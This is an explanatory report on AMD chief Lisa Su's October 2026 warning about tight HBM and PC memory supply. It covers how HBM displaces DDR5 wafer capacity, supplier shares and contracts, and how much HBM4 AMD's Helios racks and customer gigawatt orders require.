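# Lisa Su's October 2026 warning about tight HBM and PC memory supply

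## How HBM and PC memory compete for the same factories

On 6 October 2026 Lisa Su, chief executive of the American chip designer AMD, told reporters in Taipei that memory was in short supply. The shortage covered both the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI servers and the ordinary working memory in personal computers. Both are kinds of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), and three companies make most of the world's DRAM of either kind: Samsung Electronics and SK hynix in South Korea, and Micron Technology in the United States. Both products start out on silicon wafers in these companies' factories. The supply of wafers grows slowly, and while that continues, each additional gigabyte of HBM means several fewer gigabytes of other memory.

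### DRAM, DDR5 and HBM

DRAM holds the programs and data that a processor is working on. It loses its contents when the power goes off, which is why a computer also needs a disk or a flash drive. *The Memory Wall*, a primer from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the basic design as a grid of cells that each store one bit using one transistor and one capacitor. The capacitor stores the bit as an electric charge, and the transistor controls access to it. DRAM is called "dynamic" because the charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting its cells.

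DDR5 is the current standard DRAM for PCs and ordinary servers. A PC module is a narrow circuit board that holds a row of DRAM dies (chips cut from a wafer) and plugs into a slot a few centimetres from the processor. Its 64 data lines commonly run at 6.4 gigabits per second each, so the module moves about 51 gigabytes per second.

HBM uses the same kind of cell, but the maker stacks DRAM dies and joins them with vertical wires that run through the silicon. The stack sits millimetres from the processor in the same package, which leaves room for far more wires than a circuit board could carry. HBM4, the sixth generation, has 2,048 data connections per stack, double the number in the previous generation, according to *Advancement to HBM4 Will Entail Higher Costs* (2025), a note from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. At 8 gigabits per second on each connection, one stack moves about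 2 terabytes a second, forty times as much as the PC module. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, gives 11.7 gigabits per second on each connection for Samsung's HBM4, or about 3 terabytes a second per stack. Samsung's HBM2 of 2018 moved 307 gigabytes a second, according to Patsnap's *The HBM Wars*.

A stack of twelve 3-gigabyte dies holds 36 gigabytes. TrendForce also describes 48-gigabyte HBM4 stacks with twelve larger dies and 64-gigabyte stacks with sixteen.

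AI accelerators, the processors that run AI calculations, need this bandwidth because they must read a language model's stored parameters out of memory for every token (a word or a piece of one) the model produces. If the memory is slow, the accelerator spends much of its time waiting for data, however fast its arithmetic. For a model whose parameters fill 100 gigabytes, a PC with two of the DDR5 modules above would need about one second to read them once, so a single user would get about one token a second. Eight HBM4 stacks at 2 terabytes a second each would need about six thousandths of a second. Operators reduce the parameter reading per user by serving many users with each pass, but the processor must also read separate data for each user's conversation.

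### How a maker builds an HBM stack

Making HBM begins the same way as making any other DRAM. A factory prints hundreds of dies onto each wafer, layer by layer. Samsung built its HBM4 on its newest manufacturing process, known as 1c, while its rivals began with the older 1b process that they had used for the previous generation, HBM3E. A finer process fits more data into the same area and uses less power, but it also tends to produce more faulty dies at first, as 박 points out, because the factory has less experience with it.

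An HBM die is a separate design from a DDR5 die. It needs room for vertical connections and a much wider interface, and that area holds no memory cells. An HBM wafer therefore carries fewer bits than a DDR5 wafer, even before manufacturing losses.

The maker next adds vertical connections called through-silicon vias, or TSVs. It etches thousands of narrow holes into the wafer, fills them with copper, and grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper shows. The wafer is then thinner than a sheet of paper. It warps and cracks easily, and some dies that would have made good PC memory fail at this step.

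The maker then tests the dies, discards the bad ones and stacks the rest on a base die, which connects the DRAM to the processor. Samsung and Micron make their own HBM4 base dies, Samsung in its contract chip business, while SK hynix uses one from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. The makers also join the dies in different ways. SK hynix showed a 16-die HBM4 stack that used TSVs and Advanced MR-MUF, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix showcases world's first HBM4*. In Advanced MR-MUF, the maker melts the solder joints and then fills the gaps between the dies with a liquid compound that hardens.

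Stacking compounds small failure rates. Makers don't disclose their real yields, but as an illustration, if each layer has a 99% chance of being attached correctly and one bad layer ruins the stack, about 89% of 12-die stacks (0.99 to the twelfth power) and 85% of 16-die stacks will work. At 98% per layer, the figures fall to 78% and 72%. Each failed stack wastes a dozen or so dies, most of them sound.

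The maker tests the whole stack at full speed, then ships it to a packaging plant, often one of TSMC's. The plant mounts several stacks and the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring, and tests the assembly again. A fault at this point is the most expensive, since it can mean scrapping working stacks along with the accelerator. By contrast, a DDR5 die that has passed its tests needs only a simple package and a place on a module.

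### The trade ratio

Memory makers combine most of these losses into one number, the trade ratio, which is how many times as much wafer capacity a gigabyte of HBM takes as a gigabyte of DDR5. Wafer capacity is the number of wafers a factory can process in a given period. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put the ratio at three to one and added that it "only increases with future generations of HBM". In December 2025, when the remarks were made, Micron's HBM4 was still months from volume production, so the figure most likely describes HBM3E. In May 2026, when HBM4 had begun to ship, Otto (2026), in *Micron*, summarised remarks by Manish Bhatia, the company's head of operations, that HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity per bit of conventional DRAM and that the ratio is rising with each generation.

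Neither figure is specific to HBM4. Three is best treated as a minimum for HBM4, and a value between three and four would fit what Micron has said, though the four is a guess.

If the ratio is *r* and the number of wafers stays fixed, each gigabyte of HBM displaces about *r* gigabytes of DDR5. With *r* = 3, one 36-gigabyte stack displaces about 108 gigabytes of DDR5, enough for nearly seven laptops with 16 gigabytes each. With *r* = 4, the stack displaces about 144 gigabytes, enough for nine laptops.

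*Five Fun HBM Facts*, from the industry newsletter mkwsemiconductors, puts HBM at 11% of DRAM bits and 20% of DRAM revenue, with its share of bits on course to reach about 20% over four years. If *s* is HBM's share of bits and *r* is the wafer area it needs per bit relative to other DRAM, its share of wafers is *sr* / (*sr* + 1 − *s*). At a ratio of three, 11% of the bits takes 27% of the wafers, and 20% of the bits would take 43%. If makers added no wafers and got no more bits from each one, that shift alone would cut the output of all other DRAM by about 22%. To keep that output level, they would need about 28% more wafer capacity, all of it in effect for HBM.

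Micron has an interest in these numbers, since a high trade ratio helps justify high prices for HBM and for everything HBM displaces. However, outside cost estimates also suggest a high ratio. The newsletter puts the cost of HBM3, two generations before HBM4, at about 3.5 to 4 times that of DDR5. TrendForce estimated in 2025 that an HBM4 wafer would cost three to four times as much as a traditional DRAM wafer. Neither estimate confirms the exact ratio, because cost includes stacking and testing as well as wafer capacity. A rising ratio also hurts Micron. Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* lists it among the factors that Micron's managers expected to raise the company's own cost per bit.

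### Why makers cannot switch at will

A DRAM factory can in principle make either HBM or PC memory, because much of the equipment is the same. But a wafer takes roughly three months to process, and one started as HBM cannot be finished as DDR5, so the maker has to choose months in advance. The later steps for HBM need etching, grinding and stacking machines that a DDR5 line does not have. For this reason, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* counts each supplier's through-silicon via (TSV) capacity separately from the number of wafers it starts. Accelerator companies also spend months testing a maker's HBM before they accept it, and a maker cannot sell surplus stacks to PC companies.

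Contracts remove much of the remaining flexibility. By December 2025, Micron had agreed on price and volume for all the HBM it would make in 2026. According to MarketBeat, its finance chief, Mark Murphy, said in March 2026 that the company decides strategically how to divide production between HBM and other DRAM, and does not change the split on price alone. He said customers building AI systems need the two in matching quantities. Besides accelerators, an AI server has ordinary processors, which use DDR5 or similar memory.

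In earlier years makers favoured HBM because it earned more, but that explanation fits 2026 badly. According to figures from the research firm Counterpoint, cited in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter while DDR revenue rose by 500%, so HBM's share of the DRAM market by value fell. On Micron's call of 30 September 2026, reported in 鲍's *美光电话会*, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said that much higher HBM prices for 2027 were narrowing the gap in gross margin between HBM and conventional DRAM, which implies that HBM had been less profitable. If makers could move wafers freely, they would have shifted some back to DDR5 until the margins were equal. The gap is some evidence of how slowly they move wafers and how much they value their long relationships with AI customers.

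PC memory competes with ordinary server memory as well as HBM. Counterpoint finds that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, have raised demand for ordinary server processors. Cloud operators used to install about four accelerators for each such processor and now install about two. In Nvidia's newest racks, each of those processors has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, roughly triple the previous amount. TrendForce traced the rise in contract prices in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to extra orders for server modules from North American cloud companies, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). PC buyers are competing with these richer customers for much the same chips. The trade ratio doesn't apply here, because a server module takes no more wafer capacity per gigabyte than a PC module.

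### The three suppliers

Samsung leads in DRAM overall, and SK hynix leads in HBM. The table shows shares of revenue. The DRAM figures are from TrendForce, as reported by Evertiq, and the HBM figures are from Counterpoint, as reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026).

| Maker | All DRAM, third quarter of 2026 | HBM, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 37.8% | 33% |
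| SK hynix | 28.7% | 50% |
| Micron | 20.6% | 18% |

Together, the three take 87% of DRAM revenue and, allowing for rounding, all HBM revenue. China's CXMT is the next largest, with 9% of DRAM revenue by Counterpoint's count. Counterpoint expects that share to come under pressure as the big three ship more of the expensive HBM4, and technology restrictions limit the manufacturing processes CXMT can use.

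HBM suppliers' market shares are changing quickly. SK hynix had 64% a year earlier, and Samsung rose from 21% to 33% in one quarter as its HBM4 shipments grew. Counterpoint thinks Samsung could become the largest HBM supplier in 2027. This matters to AMD because it has three possible sources of HBM4 and is not the biggest customer. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to account for most HBM demand in 2027, followed by the chip designer Broadcom, with Amazon also among the leading buyers.

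### Contract prices, spot prices and long agreements

Memory has two main prices. Large buyers such as PC makers and cloud companies negotiate a contract price with the memory makers, traditionally for a quarter at a time. The spot price is what a buyer pays to buy immediately, usually through a trader. Spot prices change daily and react before contract prices do, but they cover a small part of the market, so a jump in the spot price can overstate what a large PC maker is paying that month.

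The contract price of memory can depend as much on when it is negotiated as on the state of the market. In the last quarter of 2025, Samsung's average DRAM price rose by about 40% and Micron's by about 17%. I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* links Micron's smaller rise to its earlier contract settlements. HBM contract prices swing less than those of other DRAM, which protects HBM buyers in a rally, at least until they negotiate the next year's supply.

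Since then the largest customers have moved to multi-year agreements. Micron's, which it described in June 2026, typically last five years, to the end of 2030. They are "take or pay", meaning that the customer must pay for a set volume whether or not it takes delivery. The largest agreements have a floor price and a ceiling price, and the ceiling for existing products is the market level of the second quarter of 2026. Micron had signed 16 agreements by June and 26 by the end of September. By then their remaining value was about $150 billion, and customers had pledged $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. TrendForce estimates that price ceilings now apply to nearly half of all the DRAM that customers buy across the industry.

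TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* suggests that such agreements may dampen the industry's price swings. That seems right for customers who hold them, but the agreements probably make the swings worse for everyone else. Micron says customers have already committed to more than 75% of its 2027 output. If a maker has promised 75 of every 100 units and total demand is 110, customers without agreements want 35 units but can get only 25. They face a shortage of 29%, compared with 9% across the whole market. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) describes a widening gap between companies that have locked in supply and those that have not, and calls the old habit of spot purchases and short contracts "increasingly unworkable".

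### Why new factories take years

Memory supply has grown little, despite prices that would bring much more supply in most industries. According to Counterpoint, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly five times what it had been a year before, but the quantity of memory shipped grew by only about 4%. Makers can raise output in two ways, and both are slow.

Memory makers can increase output by moving to a finer process, which fits more bits on each wafer. This used to supply much of the industry's growth, but Micron says each new process is harder to develop and brings a smaller gain than the one before. Makers can also produce more wafers, but that requires more cleanroom, the dust-free floor space where the machines stand. Some have converted space from flash storage to DRAM, which slightly increases DRAM supply but tightens the supply of flash.

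Beyond that, memory makers have to build new factories. Before construction, a company needs a site, permits and a large supply of electricity. It then puts up the building, fits out the cleanroom, installs the machines and runs trial wafers until enough of the dies work. Customers then test the product. Micron blames the slow pace on long construction times, a shortage of skilled tradespeople, complex regulation and the need for new energy infrastructure. Its plan for a second factory in Idaho, with construction starting in 2026 and operation by the end of 2028, is a fair guide to how long this takes. HBM also requires additional plants for stacking and packaging.

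IDC doubts that physical limits fully explain the tight supply. It calls supply "more controlled than constrained" and argues that memory makers are deliberately holding back because prices collapsed when they all expanded at once in earlier booms. IDC has a point, since a factory that nobody started in 2023 or 2024 cannot add supply in 2026. Current spending is harder to reconcile with restraint. Micron raised its fiscal 2026 investment budget from $18 billion to $20 billion and then to more than $25 billion, and it plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 alone. Most of the increase is for buildings, which will not produce wafers for years.

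## What Su said in Taipei on 6 October 2026

Su was in Taiwan only briefly. AMD owns no factories, so it relies on Taiwanese companies to make its chips and build servers around them. The chairmen of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, and Asus, which makes PCs, came to see her at the Mandarin Oriental hotel, according to *蘇姿丰快閃來台* (2026) from the Taiwanese news channel 三立新聞網. She planned to meet TSMC in Hsinchu that afternoon, according to NOWnews's *來台鞏固供應鏈* (2026). She took reporters' questions between the two appointments and was due to leave for South Korea the same day. She met SK hynix and Samsung there on 7 October.

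### Demand, supply and the pledge for 2027

Su's starting point was that demand for AI computing was growing fast and already exceeded AMD's ability to supply it, according to 三立新聞網's *記憶體太缺！「她」認證：須提早5年規劃產能* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *AMD to expand Taiwan supply chain investment as chip demand grows* (2026) reports a similar claim about computing chips in general. Both articles paraphrase her.

AsiaOne's *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, is the fullest English account of the session. It quotes Su as saying that AMD had "been able to increase our supply as we've gone through 2026" and was "going to substantially increase our supply in 2027". She said one purpose of the trip was to make sure that AMD's suppliers could produce more of both its main kinds of chip, central processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs,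 which include its AI accelerators).

Su gave no figure for the pledge beyond the word "substantially". She did not say whether she was counting chips or revenue, or how AMD would divide the increase between accelerators, server processors and PC processors. The division matters because these products depend on memory in different ways. AMD cannot ship an accelerator without its HBM stacks. PC and server processors use DDR5 that the computer maker usually buys separately, and a maker who cannot get DDR5 has little use for the processor. If AMD built 50% more accelerators with the same memory in each, it would need 50% more HBM from an industry whose DRAM output was barely growing.

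Her third claim was that AMD was working closely with memory makers to secure sufficient supplies. AsiaOne reports this in indirect speech.

In the same session, a reporter asked whether TSMC had discussed a possible investment in Texas with AMD. Su did not answer directly, but said demand would be very high for several years, "and so we need more advanced wafer capacity". She added that AMD now plans three to five years ahead. Her remark about wafer capacity was not about memory, since TSMC does not make DRAM. More capacity in Texas would help AMD make accelerators but would not increase the supply of memory for them.

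### Her words on memory

Su's clearest quoted remark on the shortage is that "memory is overall supply-constrained", which appears in Jules Rimmer's MarketWatch article *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026). Rimmer also quotes her on "strong demand for more compute" and as saying that "AI is incredibly good for the world". The quotations come from press conferences in Taipei and, the next day, in Seoul, but Rimmer does not say which city each came from.

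The line about AI being good for the world probably comes from Taipei, because AsiaOne quotes nearly the same words from the session there. The memory shortage very likely came up in Taipei too, though Su may not have used the exact words quoted. 三立新聞網's headline, which opens with the Chinese for "Memory is too scarce!", is timestamped 2:10 a.m. on 7 October, hours before she met the press in Seoul. Without that timestamp, Seoul would be the more natural setting for the memory line, since Su spoke about HBM there and named Samsung and SK hynix as key suppliers, as reported by 권 (2026), in *리사 수 AMD CEO "한국 게이머는 세계 최고…삼성·SK와 3~5년 내다본다"*.

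Neither AsiaOne nor MarketWatch quotes Su in Taipei naming HBM for AI servers and DRAM for PCs as two separate shortages. Her reported words support, at most, the claim that memory in general was short. That "overall" covers both kinds is an interpretation, though a sensible one given the state of the market in October. The statement in MarketWatch that demand for HBM far exceeds production is Rimmer's, not Su's. IT之家's *内存持续短缺之际，AMD CEO苏姿丰将与三星芯片部门负责人会面* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report on her trip to Seoul, describes a shortage across all kinds of memory, also as background from the reporters.

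The two full accounts also contain no figures from Su about memory, whether for the volume AMD needed or had reserved, the price, or the date by which she expected supply to catch up. Her phrase "the next several years" referred to demand. It isn't a forecast that memory will stay short for that long, because supply could grow over the same period.

### What the headlines added

Several headlines overstated Su's remarks or made them more specific. TechSpot's *AMD vows to massively increase AI chip supply in 2027* (2026) changed "substantially" to "massively" and narrowed "our supply" to AI chips, though the article itself is closer to what she said.

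TechRadar's *AMD CEO vows to 'substantially increase' chip supply in 2027* went further, saying that the extra chips were for data centres and that this was bad news for buyers of AMD's consumer products. That is a reasonable guess about AMD's priorities, since Su tied the increase in CPU and GPU production to demand from AI. But she didn't exclude PC chips in the quoted remarks, and AMD could raise output of both PC and server chips while giving most of the increase to servers.

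The 三立新聞網 headline links the memory shortage to a need to plan capacity five years ahead. But AsiaOne reports that Su mentioned a range of three to five years while talking about advanced wafers. She connected long-range planning to the memory makers more directly the next day in Seoul.

The coverage is also unclear about how much AMD will invest in Taiwan. MarketWatch's headline puts "tens of billions" in quotation marks, but the only sum in the article is the $10 billion Su pledged in the spring. Focus Taiwan reports that AMD plans to increase its investment there. Su may have hinted at a larger figure, but $10 billion is the only firm one.

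### What she had said earlier in 2026

Su had sounded less worried about memory in public at the start of the year. In early February, Liang and Wang reported in *AMD flags 2H26 turning point as MI450 shipments stay on track* that she was confident supply capacity would not hold back deliveries of the MI450, the accelerator series AMD planned to produce in volume in the second half of 2026.

The results call on which Su was said to have played down the memory shortage dates from the same time. TechRadar's *Our focus areas are enterprise* used that phrase in its headline. The article reports quarterly revenue of $10.3 billion and annual revenue of $34.6 billion, which are AMD's results for the end of 2025, so the call was the one in early February, not the one in May. The quotations don't quite support the headline. Su said the total PC market would probably be "down a bit" in 2026, and that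 AMD could still grow its PC business by concentrating on companies and on expensive machines. She was optimistic about AMD's share of a shrinking market, but she did not dispute that memory was short.

On AMD's first-quarter results call on 5 May, Su acknowledged that the memory market was tight but said, "We have secured enough supply to certainly meet and exceed our targets," according to *Lisa Su Says AMD Has Secured Critical AI Memory Supply* (2026). AMD also warned on the call that rising memory costs could weaken demand for PCs and gaming hardware later in the year. This is the clearest earlier sign that AMD saw a memory problem for PCs, though it described the problem in terms of cost and demand.

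AMD had also described shortages, longer waits and rising prices for standard DDR5 server memory in *Managing the Server Memory Market Challenge of 2026*, an article for companies that buy servers. According to the article, many businesses routinely bought more memory than they needed in 2024 and early 2025, when the extra cost was small, but memory had since become one of the main costs of a server.

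Su returned to Taipei on 20 May, ahead of the Computex trade fair, according to TrendForce's *AMD’s Lisa Su Reportedly to Visit TSMC for 2nm Capacity* (2026). The next day, AMD announced that it would invest more than $10 billion in Taiwan's AI industry. The money was for advanced packaging, substrates (the small boards on which packaged chips sit) and manufacturing rack-sized systems, none of which produces DRAM. Lee and Blanchard (2026) quote her on 22 May as saying that "the CPU market is tight" because AI agents had raised demand beyond anyone's forecast. She expected AMD's supply to rise in every quarter of 2026, with significantly more planned for 2027.

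On that May visit she also said she was satisfied with the supply of CoWoS, TSMC's process for packaging processors with HBM. DIGITIMES reports that she described memory as another pressure point in the AI chip supply chain. For much of the AI boom, such packaging had been one of the main limits on accelerator output. If AMD had enough of it, the next scarce part would limit output, and she was suggesting that this could be memory.

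In August she raised expectations again. She told analysts that their estimate of about $30 billion in 2027 revenue from AMD's Instinct accelerators was "probably too low", according to DIGITIMES's *AMD says US$30 billion estimate for 2027 Instinct revenue may be too* (2026).

### What was new in October

The promise of more supply in 2027 and the observation that memory was tight had both been made before. The change was mostly in the scope of the promise. In May, when Su was describing a tight CPU market, her promise for 2027 was about CPUs. In October she spoke of AMD's supply as a whole and of producing more CPUs and GPUs, which includes the chips that need HBM.

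Su's description of AMD's own position also changed. In May she said AMD had secured enough memory for its targets, and in October she said it was working with memory makers to secure enough. Both statements can be true. A company sets its targets partly by the supply it expects, so "enough to meet our targets" did not mean enough to satisfy every customer. She also made the May statement before telling analysts that the 2027 estimate was too low. AMD may well have had all the memory it needed for 2026 and still have been negotiating for part of 2027. Without volumes from either occasion, nobody outside the company can tell how large the remaining gap was.

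Su told reporters in Seoul that AMD had begun shipping the MI455X and the Helios racks built around it, and that all of them used HBM4. In February a memory shortage had been a risk to a product still in preparation, but by October it could delay orders that customers were waiting for.

### What AMD gains from saying it

AMD had good commercial reasons to talk about strong demand and growing supply together. Its market value had passed $1 trillion in September, and Su had encouraged investors to expect more than $30 billion of accelerator revenue in 2027. MarketWatch notes that the main index of American-listed chip shares fell by roughly a third in August as investors grew more doubtful about how long the boom would last. AMD's shares were up almost 4% on the day of her remarks. TechSpot attributes the rise to the news, but other factors probably contributed, since 三立新聞網 reported that Nvidia's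 shares also reached a record that night.

Customers need similar reassurance. A cloud company that designs a data centre around AMD's racks risks AMD failing to deliver them, and Nvidia is the obvious alternative. The message is also useful with AMD's suppliers, because a memory maker is more likely to reserve output or build a new plant for a buyer whose orders it expects to keep growing. Su made that case publicly the day before she met two of these suppliers.

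A tight market also helps to explain higher prices. In May, Su said that AMD was passing part of its rising costs on to customers. TrendForce cited manufacturers who put the price increase since March at 5–10% for consumer CPUs and 10–20% for server CPUs. AMD can even benefit from weak PC sales if they leave more memory for its server customers. Roach (2026) reports in *AMD CTO says high RAM prices ‘will free up more memory’* that AMD's technology chief, Mark Papermaster, made this point in December.

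These interests are a reason for caution about the 2027 pledge, which is easy to make without a number. They cast less doubt on her comments about memory, because publicly admitting that AMD needs more of a scarce part weakens the company's position in price negotiations and reminds investors that other companies control how fast AMD can grow.

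## How much HBM4 a Helios rack needs

Helios is AMD's first AI system in which a whole rack works as one computer. Each rack holds 72 MI455X accelerators with 31 terabytes of HBM4 between them, as much memory as about 1,900 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. At a trade ratio of three, memory makers give up about 5,800 laptops' worth of DDR5 to supply one rack. The largest customers order by the gigawatt, or several thousand racks at a time.

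### What is in the rack

According to AMD's white paper on the MI455X, the rack has 18 compute trays, each with four accelerators and one Venice server processor. Six switch trays connect every accelerator with every other, so software can treat all 72 as one machine with a shared pool of memory. An accelerator reads its own HBM4 at up to 23.3 terabytes a second, but its links to the other accelerators carry only 3.6 terabytes a second, counting both directions. Data that an accelerator needs constantly should therefore sit in its own memory.

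Each MI455X has 432 GB of HBM4 in 12 stacks. Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* gives 36 GB for each stack and a speed of about 7.6 gigabits per second on each of its 2,048 data connections. Each stack therefore provides about 1.95 terabytes a second, and all twelve provide about 23.3, which matches AMD's total. An AMD brochure lists 19.6 terabytes a second, which would need about 6.4 gigabits per second on each connection and is probably an earlier target. Samsung's HBM4 can reach 11.7 gigabits per second, far more than the MI455X needs even at 7.6. Because AMD uses many stacks, it does not need the fastest ones, which probably makes its requirements easier for memory makers to meet.

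Helios also depends on the supply of ordinary server memory, because its server processors use DDR5. Each compute tray has sixteen 64-gigabyte modules, or 1 terabyte, so a rack has 288 modules and about 18 terabytes. AMD gives a maximum of 36 terabytes in a blog post, which would fit a rack using modules with twice the capacity.

### The MI455X against its predecessor and Nvidia's Rubin

AMD's previous accelerator, the MI355X, has 288 GB of HBM3E in eight stacks and reads it at 8 terabytes a second. The MI455X has 1.5 times the capacity and 2.9 times the bandwidth. Each stack holds 36 GB in both chips, so the extra capacity comes entirely from four more stacks. Bandwidth grew more than capacity because each HBM4 stack also has twice as many data connections. Peak arithmetic speed rose fourfold in the low-precision formats that AI models commonly use, so the MI455X has less memory relative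 to its computing speed than the MI355X.

Nvidia sells its current competing accelerator, Rubin, in a rack of 72 called Vera Rubin NVL72. In its Helios brochure, AMD claims up to 50% more memory and up to 6% more bandwidth than Rubin, which implies 288 GB and about 22 terabytes a second for Nvidia's chip. StorageReview also puts the capacity advantage at 50%. The two chips are close in bandwidth, so capacity is AMD's main selling point in memory.

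An accelerator needs memory for a model's parameters and for a separate key-value cache for each user. The cache stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that the accelerator does not have to recompute them, and it grows as the conversation gets longer. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, 432 GB could hold about 860 billion parameters and 288 GB about 580 billion, but this would leave no room for the caches.

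If a model's parameters take 200 GB and the cache for each long conversation takes 10 GB, an accelerator with 288 GB has room for eight conversations, and one with 432 GB has room for 23. With 50% more memory, an accelerator can serve almost three times as many users, or let the original eight hold conversations almost three times as long.

That example overstates the difference, because operators usually spread a very large model across many accelerators. A 500-gigabyte model fills about 2% of the memory in either company's rack, so AMD's advantage in space for conversations falls back to roughly 50%. The extra memory is still useful for AI agents, which keep long records of their work, and for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token but need all of them in memory.

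The extra memory is also a disadvantage in a shortage. The HBM4 in 72 MI455X accelerators would be enough for 108 Rubins, so AMD has to secure 50% more memory than Nvidia for every accelerator it sells.

### The arithmetic for one rack

A Helios rack has 72 accelerators with 432 GB of HBM4 each, for a total of 31,104 GB. At 12 stacks per accelerator and 12 DRAM dies per stack, the rack needs 864 stacks, or 10,368 dies.

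The table converts this into DDR5 at three possible trade ratios.

| Trade ratio | DDR5 displaced by one rack | Equivalent PCs with 16 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93,312 GB | 5,832 |
| 3.5 | 108,864 GB | 6,804 |
| 4 | 124,416 GB | 7,776 |

AMD publishes the number of accelerators, the number of stacks and the memory in each accelerator, so the capacity figures are firm. Twelve dies per stack is an inference from the stack's 36 GB. A different die count per stack would change the total number of dies but not the amount of DDR5 displaced, which depends on gigabytes and the trade ratio.

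The trade ratio is the weakest input, and for HBM4 the first row is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. Each increase of 0.1 in the ratio adds about 194 PCs per rack. The amount of memory in each PC matters even more. If each PC had 32 GB, every number in the last column would halve.

The 10,368 dies are only those in finished, working stacks. If 99% of layers attach correctly, a maker has to start about 975 stacks, using 11,700 dies, to get 864 working stacks. At 98%, it has to start about 1,100 stacks, using 13,200 dies. The trade ratio already includes these losses, so adding them to the displaced DDR5 would count them twice.

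The total should also include the rack's own 18 terabytes of DDR5, which would equip about 1,150 more PCs, with no trade ratio to apply. That brings the total to about 7,000 PCs at a ratio of three, or about 10,000 at a ratio of four with the maximum server memory.

These totals assume a fixed number of wafers, and some of the displaced DDR5 would have gone into ordinary servers instead of PCs.

### From one rack to a gigawatt

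AI companies often announce orders in gigawatts, so converting an order into an amount of memory requires knowing how much power a rack uses. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* reports, citing AMD, that the coolant must remove up to 245 kilowatts of heat from a rack. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so this is a reasonable estimate of the rack's maximum power. At that power, a gigawatt would run about 4,080 racks.

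The real number of racks is probably lower. AMD says in its blog post that liquid cooling captures roughly 89% of a rack's heat and the rest goes into the room. If the 245 kilowatts covers only the heat the liquid removes, the whole rack uses about 275 kilowatts. A data centre also needs power for cooling plant, storage and the network between racks. If those add a fifth, which is an assumption, each rack accounts for 330 kilowatts and a gigawatt supports about 3,000 racks. But 245 kilowatts is a maximum, so an operator whose racks normally draw less could install more.

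| Per gigawatt | 3,000 racks | 4,080 racks |
|---|---|---|
| MI455X accelerators | 216,000 | 294,000 |
| HBM4 | 93 million GB | 127 million GB |
| HBM4 stacks | 2.6 million | 3.5 million |
| DDR5 displaced at a trade ratio of three | 280 million GB | 381 million GB |
| Equivalent PCs with 16 GB | 17 million | 24 million |

At a ratio of four, the last row becomes 23 million to 32 million. PC makers sell around 250 million machines a year, so one gigawatt of Helios uses wafer capacity that could have supplied memory for roughly a tenth of them. The customer may take more than a year to install that gigawatt, which would spread out the effect.

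### What customers have ordered

Anthropic's order is the easiest to convert into racks and HBM4 stacks. *AAI 2026* (2026), AMD's press release for its July launch event, announced that Anthropic would deploy up to two gigawatts of MI455X accelerators in Helios racks. The full two gigawatts would take 6,000 to 8,200 racks and 5 to 7 million stacks of HBM4, but Anthropic could end up installing less.

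OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy six gigawatts of AMD accelerators over several generations. The first gigawatt is for the MI450 series and needs about 3 million stacks of HBM4. If all six gigawatts used the MI455X, they would need 16 to 21 million stacks and displace enough DDR5 for 105 to 143 million PCs at a ratio of three. Those totals overstate the agreement's effect on HBM4 demand, because AMD plans to introduce the MI500 series in 2027 and the MI600 in 2028, and those chips may have a different amount of memory or a newer kind.

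Oracle initially committed to 50,000 accelerators, according to TechRadar's *AMD embraces Meta-backed Open Rack Wide form factor*. That comes to just under 700 racks, 600,000 stacks and 21.6 million gigabytes of HBM4, and the calculation is easier because it needs no assumption about power. Meta is also preparing for what AMD calls gigawatt-scale deployments. Adding all these orders together could count some racks twice, because an AI developer can run its models on racks that a cloud company owns.

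The amount of HBM4 due in a single year matters more for the shortage than the lifetime total. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that an analyst on AMD's results call of 3 November referred to roughly three gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027. In Kovar's account, Su did not dispute the figure and said AMD knew which data centres the accelerators were going to. Three gigawatts of Helios would require 9,000 to 12,200 racks and 8 to 11 million stacks of HBM4.

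AMD's revenue hopes and the three gigawatts seem to imply about the same number of racks. TechRadar reported in 2025 that a Helios rack on display was worth about $3 million. At that price, 9,000 to 12,200 racks would bring in $27 billion to $37 billion, close to the $30 billion figure for 2027 accelerator revenue that Su called "probably too low" in August. This is a rough check, because the price may have changed since 2025 and some of the money would go to the companies that assemble the racks.

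### When production and shipments began

On AMD's third-quarter 2025 results call, Su said the company would start deploying OpenAI's first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*. AMD described the Helios racks as "now in production" when it launched them on 23 July 2026. 三立新聞網's *AMD「太陽神」抗輝達！蘇媽親宣Helios機櫃量產 背板股名單一次看* (2026) reported that Su had announced full mass production.

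The Next Web and the analyst firm ABI Research gave a later timetable, with AMD shipping engineering samples in the second half of 2026 and beginning mass production in the second quarter of 2027. That is hard to reconcile with what followed. *AMD 리사 수, 韓 AI 생태계와 전방위 협력 확대...왜?* (권, 2026) dates the start of full-scale supply to the end of the third quarter of 2026. On the November call, Su said AMD had begun shipping the MI455X "in volume" during that quarter, and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first racks online.

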